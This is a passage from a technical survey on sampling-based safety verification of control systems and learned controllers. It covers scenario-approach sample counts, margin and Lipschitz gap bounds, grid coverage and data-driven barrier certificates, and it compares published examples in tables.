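The same inequality follows from *split conformal prediction*, a method for attaching error rates to a machine learning model's predictions. The user holds back N samples from training, scores each one, and sorts the scores. If there are no ties, a new score is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 gaps around the old ones, so it exceeds the (k + 1)th largest with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1) on average. The exact probability varies with the held-back samples and follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. Lin and Bansal score each run by how close it comes to failure and get the same guarantee as the scenario approach. They also prove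 that split conformal prediction in general reduces to a scenario program in which the user discards some of the constraints.

Since verification always uses fresh samples, the designer can keep improving the network between tests without increasing N. Lin and Bansal retrained their networks on simulated outcomes and then verified them at ε = 10⁻⁴. Retraining raised the verified volume from 0 to 0.19 for a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, and from 0.782 to 0.8 for the three cars.

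### Black-box controllers and the SAVER toolbox

The one-number test does not need a learned rating. In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella and Ames (2022) test controllers whose workings they do not know. They use a barrier function h, which is negative at unsafe states, and record its value at regular times during each run. The fitted number γ is the smallest ratio h(next state)/|h(current state)| in the data. If γ ≥ 0, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run stays safe for the whole recorded period with probability at least 1 − ε. A negative γ means that a recorded step ended in an unsafe state.

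Akella and Ames use the Robotarium, a testbed for small wheeled robots, as their example. Each sample consists of starting and target poses for three robots, so n = 18, and h is the smallest distance between any two robots minus the required distance. They drew 100 samples in the simulator and followed each for 100 steps. Only whole runs are independent, so N = 100, and for ε = 0.05 the confidence is 99.4 percent. The simulator passed, but the physical robots produced counterexamples, which no number of simulated runs could have ruled out.

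*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) extends the test to systems with random noise. Each run has its own noise and starting state, and the tester records one safety score per run. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a fresh run scores at least as high as the worst of the N recorded runs with probability at least 1 − ε. The noise can take a different random value at every moment of the run without affecting the count.

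The worst sample can be a very cautious summary, as a comparison in *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates. SAVER is a Python toolbox that checks whether a network's output stays in a chosen set. It calculates each sampled output's signed distance from the set's boundary, and the largest of these distances is how far the set must expand or can shrink. This is again a scenario program with d = 1. The toolbox also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of distances. This method needs ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, where ε is the permitted error, so its sample count grows with 1/ε² instead of the scenario program's 1/ε.

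| Test | Required probability | Samples, scenario method | Samples, distribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, heavy-tailed random inputs | 0.999 | 12,510 | 3,800,452 |
| Digit classifier, noisy image | 0.99 | 1,251 | 38,005 |
| Taxiing aircraft, noisy camera | 0.9 | 126 | 381 |

All three tests used β = 0.001. In the first row, the exact scenario condition would need only 6,905 samples. The distribution method requires far more samples, but it finds tighter sets. In the first test, the original set was a disk of radius 20,000. The scenario method could shrink the radius only to about 16,221, because a few of the 12,510 outputs were extremely large. The distribution method shrank it to about 767, with a slightly weaker guarantee of 99.8 percent because the estimated distribution may be off by 0.001. Tolerating a fixed number of failures is a compromise between the two methods.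 With 100,000 samples, a tester could discard roughly the 70 largest outputs and still guarantee 99.9 percent.

The aircraft had to be within 1 meter of the runway's centerline after taxiing 100 meters. Neither method could certify this with 90 percent probability. The scenario method widened the limit to 2.25 meters, and the distribution method widened it to 1.9 meters. The extra samples were practical here because all 381 simulations took two hours.

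### Replacing the number of parameters with a margin

A designer who must fit many numbers to the samples can limit their size instead. Lauer considers constraints of the form

g(θ, x) = ψ(x)·φ(θ) + η(x),

where ψ(x) is a list of numbers calculated from the input, φ(θ) is an equally long list calculated from the design, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Any polynomial constraint whose exponents are certain can take this form. Let τ be the largest Euclidean length that ψ(x) can have and Λ the largest that φ(θ) can have. The designer picks a margin m > 0 before sampling and looks for a design with g(θ, xᵢ) ≤ −m on every sample, instead of merely g(θ, xᵢ) ≤ 0. Lauer's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β, every such design satisfies

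V(θ) ≤ 2τΛ/(m√N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

The bound also covers designs that miss the margin on some samples, but with an extra term. A sample adds nothing to this term if it has the full margin, 1/N if it has none, and an amount proportional to its shortfall if it is in between.

The number of decision variables drops out because the proof measures flexibility by the *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well the best design can match a random pattern. Each sample gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how large the average of sign × g(θ, xᵢ) can be, in expectation, when θ is chosen after the signs are known. For given signs, the sum of these terms is at most Λ times the length of the signed sum of the ψ(xᵢ). Since the signs are random, the ψ(xᵢ) partly cancel, and this length is at most τ√N on average. Dividing by N gives a bound of τΛ/√N, which doesn't depend on the number of entries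 in the lists. The margin enters because the proof replaces the sharp line between pass and fail with a ramp of width m, and the wider the ramp, the less a chance fit to the samples can change the result.

Setting the bound equal to ε gives the sample count:

N ≥ (2τΛ/m + √(ln(1/β)/2))² / ε².

For τΛ/m = 2, β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the margin method needs 343,216 samples. This is fewer than the simple scenario formula requires when d is at least 1,710, and fewer than the exact scenario condition requires when d is above about 3,250. The margin method's count grows with 1/ε², so a stricter ε favors the standard approach. At ε = 0.001, the margin method needs 34.3 million samples, which is fewer than the simple formula requires only when d is at least 17,154.

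The theorem does not require convexity, and it holds for all designs at once. An engineer can therefore stop an optimizer early or adjust the result by hand without losing the guarantee, as long as the design still has the margin on the samples. Lauer extends the theorem to combinations of several constraints, including "at least one of these must hold", and the bound then has a term for each constraint. However, the designer has to know limits on τ and Λ in advance, and Lauer recommends the standard approach when these are large.

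Lauer's numerical example is a convex problem with d = 500 and β = 0.01. The rows below use m = 0.5, and the exact-condition column applies the binomial sum to the same problem.

| N | Scenario bound, simple formula | Scenario bound, exact condition | Measured V, scenario design | Margin bound | Measured V, margin design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 1 | 0.536 | 0.447 | 0.174 | 0.000 |
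| 3,000 | 0.336 | 0.183 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0 |

The margin bound is much better at 1,000 samples, but the exact scenario condition is better at 20,000. The margin designs were safer than their bounds guarantee. With 3,000 samples or more, they satisfied the constraint for every possible input, and their objective value was less than 3 percent worse. When Lauer allowed each decision variable only ten possible values, which makes the problem nonconvex, the margin bounds did not change. An extension of the scenario theorem to such problems gave a bound of 0.115 at 20,000 samples.

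Lauer removes the dependence on d, the number of decision variables. The scenario bound never depended on the input dimension n, but the margin method can introduce that dependence through τ. In Lauer's example, ψ(x) is the input itself, and all inputs have length 1, so τ = 1. If the inputs instead filled a 500-dimensional unit cube, τ would be √500, or about 22, and the method would need about 270 times as many samples for the same Λ and m.

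Whether the method helps with a large network also depends on the norms. If a designer freezes the hidden layers and fits only the last one, the output is a dot product of the last layer's weights and the hidden activations, which is the form that Lauer requires. With a million such weights and τΛ/m = 2, the number of samples required at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 falls from 2 × 10⁸ to 343,216. But a vector of a million activations between 0 and 1 can have a norm as large as 1,000, and Λ would then have to be m/500 to keep τΛ/m at 2. If the designer trains all the layers, the constraint generally no longer has the form that Lauer requires.

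### VC-dimension and scenario counts for the same barrier function

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) derives several of these bounds for one task. The system's equations are known, but the distribution of the random disturbance that acts on it at each step is not, and N independent samples of the disturbance are available. Wu, Wagner and colleagues fit a polynomial barrier function h with d coefficients. The function must be at most zero outside the safe set, and a step from inside the safe set may reduce it by no more than a fixed proportion. If h is positive before a step, it is therefore still positive afterward.

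If h is linear in its coefficients, the VC dimension of the fitting problem is at most d, and a sufficient count is

N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/β) + d · ln(40/ε)).

For the scenario approach, Wu and colleagues use the simple formula.

A polynomial of degree 8 in two state coordinates has 45 coefficients. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the VC formula gives 190,764 samples and the scenario formula gives 10,382. Most of the difference comes from the factor ln(40/ε), which multiplies d in the VC formula.

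The scenario guarantee is also stronger than the VC guarantee, which covers one state at a time. Under the VC result, for any particular state, with confidence 1 − β, a fresh disturbance breaks the step condition there with probability at most ε. A trajectory visits many states that depend on earlier disturbances, so Wu and colleagues cannot combine these guarantees into one for the whole trajectory. In the scenario version, they require the step condition to hold at every safe state for each sampled disturbance, and they enforce this with algebraic methods for polynomials. The probability that a fresh disturbance breaks the condition at one or more safe states is then at most ε. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so a system that starts where h is positive stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 0.01 and five steps, this is about 95 percent.

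However, the scenario count requires h to be linear in its coefficients and the solution to be globally optimal. The VC count also holds for local optima and for other kinds of functions, provided their VC dimension is finite and known.

Both versions require the step condition to hold for every sampled disturbance, and this can be too strict. For a jet engine model with large disturbances, Wu and colleagues found no usable barrier function of this kind for any ε up to 0.99. They then turned to a stochastic barrier function, which has to satisfy its condition only on average over the disturbances, and obtained a useful bound on the probability of remaining safe for one step. The sample count for this type comes from Rademacher complexity, as in Lauer's theorem, and contains no d:

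N ≥ (U²/s²) · (2R + √(2 ln(1/β)))².

Here U limits the length of the vector of coefficients, R limits the length of the vector of polynomial terms that they multiply, and s is the permitted error in the average. With U = 8 and s = 0.01, which Wu and colleagues used for a two-coordinate example, and β = 0.001, the formula requires about 21 million disturbance samples even if R is only 1. Drawing them is quick when a computer can generate the disturbances, and the optimization stays small because it uses only their average. The resulting guarantee covers a single step from each state separately.

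## How a Lipschitz bound extends the result from samples to every input

A scenario guarantee allows failures on a fraction ε of inputs, and the tester does not know which ones. A certified Lipschitz bound can rule out these failures if the tested inputs have enough margin and leave no large region untested. With either a grid or random samples, the number of tests is manageable for inputs with two or three coordinates but usually far too large for inputs with nine.

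### Placing the tests on a grid

Suppose that every input lies within a distance ρ of a tested one, and that f is at most −Lρ at every tested input. For any input x, choose a tested input xᵢ within ρ of it. Then

f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −Lρ + Lρ = 0,

so x is safe. If the smallest margin in the tests is m, the argument works for any ρ up to m/L.

To cover a cube with sides of length 1, the tester cuts each side into k equal parts and tests the center of each of the kⁿ small cubes. Every input is then within 1/(2k) of a center in the largest-coordinate norm, so k must be at least L/(2m). With L = 1 and m = 0.05, k is 10, which gives the 10ⁿ tests of the earlier covering example. If the smallest margin is 0.025 instead, k doubles and the tester needs 2ⁿ times as many tests.

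If L = 1 holds only in the Euclidean norm, the corners of each small cube are √n/(2k) from its center, so k must be at least L√n/(2m). In nine dimensions, k is 30 instead of 10, and the grid has about 2 × 10¹³ points.

The same argument covers a design fitted to the grid values. From here on, let f(θ, x) ≤ 0 be the requirement that an input x imposes on a design θ. In Samari and colleagues' version, the designer finds the smallest μ for which some θ satisfies f(θ, xᵢ) ≤ μ at every grid point. If this minimum, μ*, satisfies μ* + Lρ ≤ 0, the fitted design is safe for every input. The argument holds regardless of how the designer found θ, the number of decision variables, or whether the problem is convex, as long as L is a valid bound for that θ.

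Let −m be the smallest μ that any design could achieve if the constraint applied at every input. A grid imposes the constraint at only some inputs, so μ* is at most −m, and the check succeeds whenever Lρ ≤ m. A designer who knew m could choose a fine enough grid in advance. In practice m is rarely known, and a failed check could mean either that the grid is too coarse or that no safe design of the chosen form exists.

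### From a small violation probability to a small violation

Random samples leave gaps of uneven size. But if a design violates the constraint badly at one input, the Lipschitz bound means it also violates the constraint at all nearby inputs, which together have some minimum probability. The scenario theorem limits the total probability of inputs that violate the constraint, so it also limits the size of the violation.

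Let g(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a random input lands within a distance r of a given point, valid for every point in the input set. Suppose the scenario solution has a violation probability V of at most ε, and its worst violation is v > 0, at the input x̄. Within a distance v/L of x̄, f has not had room to fall to zero, so all those inputs violate the constraint. Therefore

g(v/L) ≤ V ≤ ε, and so v ≤ L · g⁻¹(ε).

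The right-hand side is the *gap function*, h(ε) = L · g⁻¹(ε). The scenario theorem gives V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β, so the limit on the worst violation holds with the same confidence. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (Kanamori and Takeda, 2010) introduced this reasoning for inputs in Euclidean space. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extended it to any input set with a distance and expressed it through g.

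For uniform samples from the unit cube and the largest-coordinate norm, the corners determine g. A ball of radius r is itself a cube with sides of 2r, but if its center is a corner of the unit cube, only a part with sides of r lies inside. Hence g(r) = rⁿ and

h(ε) = L · ε^(1/n).

For this to work as a safety test, every sampled value must be at most −h(ε). With L = 1 and m = 0.05, that requires ε = 0.05ⁿ. The table compares the resulting sample counts with those for the grid and for a plain scenario guarantee, for a finished system (d = 1) and β = 10⁻⁶.

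| Input dimension n | Grid, every input safe | Random samples, every input safe | Random samples, 99.9% of inputs safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 270 | 13,809 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,520 | 13,809 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 110,518 | 13,809 |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹² | 13,809 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 13,809 |

In one or two dimensions, a guarantee for every input takes fewer samples than the 99.9 percent guarantee, but from three dimensions up it takes more. To guarantee every input, random sampling needs about 14 · 2ⁿ times as many tests as the grid. The factor 2ⁿ comes from the corners, and the factor 14, which is ln(1/β), comes from the chance of an unlucky draw.

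Lin and Bansal's three-car test, an ordinary scenario batch, had n = 9 and ε = 10⁻³. If the starting states had filled a unit cube, the gap under this bound would have been 0.46L. Since f can change by at most L across the cube, every run would have needed a margin of nearly half the largest possible change.

Kanamori and Takeda calculated the gap for inputs in a ball of radius 1, with L = 1 in the Euclidean norm, ten decision variables and β = 0.01. They sampled from a normal distribution cut off at the edge of the ball.

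| Samples | ε | Gap, n = 3 | Gap, n = 10 | Gap, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,083 | 0.009 | 0.283 | 0.752 | 0.963 |
| 6,257 | 0.003 | 0.195 | 0.661 | 0.894 |
| 18,779 | 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.584 | 0.833 |

Taking nine times as many samples halves the gap in three dimensions but reduces it by only about 14 percent in twenty dimensions. A gap of 0.833 is also of little use, because with L = 1, a single test at the center of the ball already guarantees that f is at most 1 higher anywhere else in the ball.

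### Checking the worst case after the design is finished

A designer can also solve a small scenario program first and then use fresh samples to estimate the worst violation of the solution. This avoids solving an optimization problem with a huge number of constraints, and d no longer affects the count. If the designer draws M fresh inputs, the true maximum of f exceeds the largest sampled value by δ or more only if every sample misses the ball of radius δ/L around the worst input. With confidence 1 − β this does not happen, as long as

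M ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − g(δ/L))).

Kanamori and Takeda tried this on an investment problem. The designer chooses a portfolio whose ratio of return to risk should stay close to the best achievable ratio for any expected asset returns within a given range. The input dimension is the number of assets. They solved the program with 1,000 scenarios and calculated M for β = 0.01. For a precision of about 0.2, they needed 1,243 fresh samples with three assets, about 114 million with ten, and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ with twenty. Relaxing the precision to about 0.9 with twenty assets reduced M to 8,910.

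With twenty assets, they instead estimated the distribution of the violations. Keeping the error in any probability to at most 0.002 takes 662,290 samples, regardless of the number of assets, but the result again describes only how often violations of a given size occur.

If the inputs have no bounded range, as with a normal distribution, points far from the center have almost no probability around them, so no positive g(r) is valid everywhere. In this case, Kanamori and Takeda choose a ball that contains 99 percent of the distribution, sample only inside it, and apply the gap there. This limits the violation for 99 percent of inputs but not for the rest. With L = 1, about 20,000 samples and ten decision variables, the limit is 0.89 in three dimensions and 4.79 in twenty.

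### The error in the optimal value

Let J_N be the minimum objective value of the scenario program, and let J be the minimum over designs that are safe for every input. The scenario program has fewer constraints, so J_N ≤ J. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound the difference for convex programs in which the designer knows at least one design θ₀ that satisfies the constraint for every input with some margin s > 0.

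They prove the bound with duality theory, but a direct argument also works. With confidence 1 − β, the scenario solution violates the constraint by at most h = h(ε) at any input. Take a weighted average of the two designs, with weight h/(h + s) on θ₀ and s/(h + s) on the scenario solution. By convexity, the constraint function of this average is at most

(s · h − h · s)/(h + s) = 0

for every input. The average is therefore safe everywhere, so J cannot be larger than its cost. If the cheapest permitted design, ignoring the constraint, costs J₀, then

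0 ≤ J − J_N ≤ κ · h(ε), where κ = (cost of θ₀ − J₀)/s.

If the designer is simply minimizing the largest value of some function over all inputs, κ = 1.

One of their examples has two decision variables and one uncertain number, an angle x drawn uniformly from the full circle. The designer picks the point (θ₁, θ₂) in the unit square that maximizes θ₁ + θ₂, subject to θ₁ cos x + θ₂ sin x ≤ 1 for every angle. Together, these constraints keep the point inside the unit disk, so the largest possible sum is √2. The Lipschitz constant is √2, a ball of radius r has probability r/π, and the origin satisfies every constraint with a margin of 1, which gives κ = 2. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the designer needs 6,636 scenarios, and the resulting sum exceeds √2 by at most 2 · √2 · π · 0.001, or about 0.009. Dividing both coordinates of the solution by 1.0045 gives a point that satisfies the constraint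 for every angle.

Here n = 1, and the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In higher dimensions, it shrinks much more slowly. The number of disjoint balls of radius r that fit in an n-dimensional set grows like r⁻ⁿ. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so some ball has a probability no larger than a constant times rⁿ, and g(r) cannot exceed that. To get the value to within δ, a designer must set ε = g(δ/(κL)), which is at most of order (δ/(κL))ⁿ. The number of scenarios is proportional to 1/ε, so it grows at least like (κL/δ)ⁿ.

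Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues write this growth as ε⁻ⁿ, where ε is the precision of the value (δ here), not the violation probability. They suspect that the growth is inherent in bounding optimal values by sampling. For general Lipschitz functions, no method avoids it. The growth depends on the dimension of the set that the inputs actually fill, which was 1 in their study of power-network disturbances.

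### Why the sampled constraints need tightening

A small gap does not make the scenario solution safe for every input. In the earlier example of finding the largest number that does not exceed any number between 0 and 1, the sampled answer is almost surely too high. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use this example to show a general difficulty. If f is convex in the input, the worst inputs for a design typically lie on the boundary of the input set, where random samples usually have zero probability of landing. An optimizer that pushes the design to the limit of the sampled constraints will then almost surely violate the constraints at the worst inputs.

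The designer can prevent this by requiring f(θ, xᵢ) ≤ −h(ε) at every sample. The gap argument then applies to f + h(ε). With confidence 1 − β, this sum is at most h(ε) for every input, so f is at most zero. In the example, L = 1 and g(r) = r, so h(0.01) = 0.01. The designer takes the smallest of 1,375 samples and subtracts 0.01. The result is at most 0 unless every sample is above 0.01, which has probability of about one in a million. The result can be up to 0.01 lower than necessary.

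Tightening requires a design that can meet the stricter constraints. Samari and colleagues avoid fixing the margin in advance. They minimize μ as on the grid, but over N random samples, and then check whether

μ* + L · g⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

The survey takes ε from the exact scenario theorem, as the value that V stays below with probability 1 − β for the given N and d. It uses the gap h(ε) to certify that a design is safe, while earlier work by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues uses the same gap to bound the error in an optimal value.

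### Filling every cell with random samples

The gap argument relies on the scenario theorem, so it also requires convexity. A designer who fits a neural network to the samples can use a cruder argument, which divides the cube into C equal cells small enough that f changes by at most δ within each. If every cell contains at least one sample, the largest value of f over the samples is within δ of its largest value over the whole cube. This holds for every function with the given Lipschitz constant at once, so the designer can fit any number of parameters by any method, as long as the fitted function satisfies the bound on L.

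Lyu (2025), in *A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage*, calculates how many uniform samples this takes. In the Euclidean norm, each side of the cube must have L√n/δ divisions, rounded up, and C is this number to the nth power. A given cell stays empty after N samples with probability (1 − 1/C)^N. Adding this up over all C cells shows that the chance of any empty cell is at most C · e^(−N/C), which is at most β when

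N ≥ C · ln(C/β).

Lyu derives essentially the same sample count with a longer argument, which uses the variance of the number of empty cells. An earlier analysis used the average time until the last cell fills and gave a count proportional to 1/β.

Lyu's main example has n = 2, L = 1, δ = 0.025 and β = 0.005. Each side needs 57 divisions, so there are C = 3,249 cells. The new formula gives 43,486 samples, compared with 2,852,379 from the earlier analysis. In simulations with one to three dimensions, filling every cell took on average 72 to 80 percent as many samples as the new formula gives, so a better proof could not lower the number much.

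A grid of 29 × 29 = 841 test points, placed at the centers of the cells, achieves the same precision with certainty. With random sampling, about 10,800 samples are enough if the designer has one finished function and only needs a sample near its worst input. A guarantee that covers all functions with L = 1 simultaneously raises the number to 43,486.

The improvement affects only the dependence on β. In nine dimensions, the same precision requires 120 divisions per side and C is about 5 × 10¹⁸, so the designer would need at least that many samples at any confidence level.

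Having a sample in every cell also only limits how far the true maximum can be above the sampled one. Lyu trained a neural network to satisfy an inequality throughout a two-dimensional region, once with 43,486 sample points and once with 2,852,379. The satisfaction rates were 99.19 and 99.15 percent, respectively. The smaller sample was just as good for training, but neither trained network satisfied the inequality everywhere, and no number of samples could have guaranteed that one would.

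Some problems fall between convex programs and arbitrary networks. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider designs that combine continuous variables with yes-or-no choices and become convex programs once the choices are fixed. With K possible combinations of choices, it is enough to replace β by β/K. Ten choices give K = 1,024, which adds only about 7 to ln(1/β).

Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, remove the convexity requirement by approximating the set of all designs with a finite list. If every possible design stays within δ/4 of a single design on a list of K at every input, ln K replaces d in the sample count. However, the worst case found from the samples must also be within δ/4 of the true worst case, instead of δ. When g(r) is proportional to rⁿ, this tighter tolerance multiplies the Lipschitz-based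 count by 4ⁿ, or about 10¹² in twenty dimensions.

### A million samples in twenty dimensions

Assif and colleagues also give an example simple enough to compare the actual error with the bounds. There is one design variable θ between 0 and 1, and the input x is uniform on the cube of half-width 1, so each of its n coordinates lies between −1 and 1. The designer wants to minimize the largest value of

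f(θ, x) = θ‖x‖ − ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. (Their paper uses x for the design and θ for the input.) For a given θ, the worst inputs have ‖x‖ = θ/2, where f = θ²/4. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, and the correct optimal value is 0.

With N random inputs, the designer minimizes the largest sampled value of f. Every sampled value rises with θ, so the designer still chooses θ = 0, which is correct. But the estimated worst case is −s², where s is the smallest norm among the samples, and the error is s². A random input has ‖x‖ ≤ s with probability sⁿ. The smallest of N norms is typically where N · sⁿ is about 1, which gives s ≈ N^(−1/n) and

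error ≈ N^(−2/n).

For n = 20 and a million scenarios, this is 10^(−0.6), or about 0.25. Assif and colleagues measured an average error of about 0.25 over 25 draws. For n = 50 they measured about 0.5. By its formula, f ranges from −1 to 1/4, not from −1 to 1 as they describe, so an error of 0.25 is a fifth of its range.

This happens because random points in a high-dimensional cube almost never come near its center. An input has ‖x‖ ≤ 1/2 only if all 20 coordinates are between −1/2 and 1/2, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, so a million samples contain about one such input on average.

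The scenario guarantee still holds. The program has two decision variables, θ and the upper limit on f. For N = 10⁶ and β = 10⁻⁶, the exact theorem limits the violation probability to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The true violation probability is typically around 10⁻⁶, because f exceeds the estimated maximum only at inputs closer to the center than any sample. The estimated maximum is therefore a valid upper limit for almost all inputs, even though it is too low by a fifth of the function's range.

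The Lipschitz bound does worse than the actual error. In the largest-coordinate norm L = 2, because f changes with ‖x‖ at a rate of θ − 2‖x‖, which is never below −2 or above 1. The cube has sides of 2, so a ball of radius r around a corner has probability (r/2)ⁿ. The gap is

h(ε) = 2 · 2 · ε^(1/n) = 4ε^(1/n),

and with ε = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and n = 20 this is about 2.3. Since f only ranges over 1.25, the bound gives the designer no information. Lowering it to 0.25 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ scenarios.

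Most of the difference between 2.3 and 0.25 comes from two features of this function that the bound ignores. First, the worst input for θ = 0 is at the center of the cube, where a ball contains 2ⁿ times as much probability as at a corner. Using this would halve the gap to about 1.15. Second, f is nearly flat around its maximum and falls by only s² at a distance s, while the Lipschitz bound allows for a fall of 2s. Using this too lowers the gap to 0.33. The rest is the difference between a typical draw and one that is unlucky at the level of β.

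When Assif and colleagues replaced the cube with a standard normal distribution over all of space, the error after a million scenarios rose to about 0.45 for n = 20 and 1.3 for n = 50. The Lipschitz bound does not apply in this version because f gets steeper without limit as ‖x‖ grows.

A designer who knew the shape of f could place one test at the center of the cube and find the exact value. With uniform random sampling, even the actual error shrinks very slowly. In twenty dimensions, halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many scenarios, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10²⁰ scenarios.

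## Measured sample counts for barrier certificates learned from data

A *barrier certificate* is a function B of a system's state that is low where the system can start and high where it is unsafe, and that cannot rise from the low level to the high one in the time available. If such a function exists, no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set in that time. Engineers who do not know the system's equations can fit B to sampled pairs of a state and the state that follows it. The fit shows that the conditions hold at the sampled states, and a Lipschitz bound extends them to the other states. In published tests, the method needs about a million sampled states for a system with one state coordinate and several million for a system with three.

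### From single steps to a certificate

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, work with systems that have random noise. They look for a function B that is never negative and numbers λ > 1 and c ≥ 0 such that

- B(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x,
- B(x) ≥ λ for every unsafe state x,
- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c for every state x.

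The expected value of B starts at 1 or less and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most 1 + cT. B is at least λ in every unsafe state. A version of Markov's inequality for whole trajectories then limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps to (1 + cT)/λ.

The fitting takes four steps:

1. Choose a template for B, such as a quadratic polynomial with Q unknown coefficients. B(x) is linear in these coefficients, so the problem is convex.
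2. Draw N states at random. Run the system for one step from each of them, many times over, and use the average of B over the outcomes in place of the expected value.
3. Allow every inequality to fail by at most μ at the sampled states, and minimize μ. Include the required limit on (1 + cT)/λ as a further constraint. The decision variables are the coefficients, λ, c and μ, so d = Q + 3. If the minimum μ* is negative, the inequalities hold at the samples with a slack of |μ*|.
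4. Accept the certificate if the slack is at least as large as the gap L · g⁻¹(ε), or *Lipschitz correction*, with ε from the exact scenario theorem.

### One, two and three dimensions

A shorter paper, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, fixes the correction in advance and calculates N from it. If the tester permits a correction of δ, the violation probability must be at most

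(δ/L)ⁿ.

(The paper writes this as (ε/L)ⁿ, with ε for the correction.) The number of samples is roughly proportional to the inverse, (L/δ)ⁿ.

Their example is a heated room whose temperature should stay below 28 °C for 15 minutes. With n = 1, L = 2,160, δ = 0.03 and β = 0.005, the permitted violation probability is 1.389 × 10⁻⁵, and the formula gives 1,018,779 states. Averaging over the noise takes 4,445 runs from each state, or about 4.5 billion steps in all. The slack was 0.0761, above δ, so they concluded that the room stays safe with probability at least 0.9. With the same L and δ, a second coordinate would raise the number of states to nearly 100 billion.

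The term (δ/L)ⁿ is correct for a state set with sides of length 1, but the temperatures in this example range from 17 to 30 °C. A uniform sample lands within r degrees of a given end with probability r/13. The correction for 1,018,779 states is therefore about 0.39 instead of 0.03, which exceeds the slack. The longer paper includes the size of the state set in g.

That paper also fits a controller and a certificate together. The controller sets a room's heater, and each sample consists of a temperature and a heater setting, so n = 2. The table shows the correction and the minimum μ* for two required levels of safety over 300 minutes.

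| Sampled pairs | Lipschitz correction | μ*, 80% safety | μ*, 90% safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | −0.48 | −0.45 |
| 10,000 | 3 | −0.42 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.952 | −0.43 | 1.37 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.246 | −0.41 | 2.08 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.174 | −0.35 | 2.09 |

In two dimensions the correction shrinks like 1/√N. At 80 percent safety, the slack hardly changes as pairs are added, and the check succeeds at 1.5 million pairs, once the correction is smaller than the slack. At 90 percent, slack appeared with 1,000 pairs only because there were too few constraints. It is gone at 10,000 pairs, and further sampling cannot restore it because each new pair only adds constraints, so a designer would need a different template or different settings.

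For n = 3, Salamati and colleagues verify the temperatures of three connected rooms over 15 minutes. The quadratic template has 10 coefficients, so d = 13. They draw six million states with 400 noise runs each, or 2.4 billion steps. The slack of 0.46 exceeds the correction of 0.394, so the check succeeds, and the rooms stay safe with probability at least 0.8 at a stated confidence of 99 percent. A three-coordinate model of a car keeping its lane also takes six million states, and its slack exceeds the correction by only 0.01.

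Two details weaken the three-room guarantee. First, the value L = 1.5 is estimated from data and is too low for some of the constraints, since the slope of the fitted B reaches about 4.7 when all three rooms are at 30 °C. With L = 4.7, the correction would be 1.2. A tester can repair this by checking the conditions that involve only B directly from its formula. Only the step condition involves the unknown system, and that condition varies much more slowly than the others. Second, the bound on the error in the noise averages allows a 0.5 percent chance of a large error at each state, but the stated confidence counts this chance only once. Across six million states, the bound would allow 30,000 large errors, although they are very unlikely with noise as small as in this example.

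If a fourth room were added and the slack and L stayed the same, the tester would need about 350 million states. With nine rooms, it would need about 6 × 10¹⁸.

### The Lipschitz method and a scenario method on the same systems

Nejati and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the method for systems without noise, where one step from each state is enough and the step condition becomes B(next state) ≤ B(x) + c. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) reran that method and compared it with their own, which needs no Lipschitz constant in discrete time.

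Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories from random initial states and use a neural network as the certificate. To get a useful after-the-fact scenario bound, their training procedure keeps a short list of trajectories. At each step it adjusts the network to do better on the worst trajectory in the list. It adds a new trajectory only if the network does at least as badly on it and improving on it would require a conflicting change. They prove that training on the list alone would give the same network, so the length of the list serves as k in the scenario bound. If some trajectories still violate the conditions at the end, the procedure discards the listed ones and trains again, and the discarded trajectories also count toward k.

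The first comparison used a DC motor with two state coordinates. A follow-up paper, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), added a continuous-time jet engine model, also with two coordinates. Both papers include a four-coordinate system, and the table gives the discrete-time version.

| System | Lipschitz method | Its guarantee | Scenario method | Its guarantee |
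|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, n = 2 | 257,149 state pairs, 749 s | Every start is safe, confidence 99% | 1,000 trajectories, 0.9 s | Risk at most 1%, confidence 99% |
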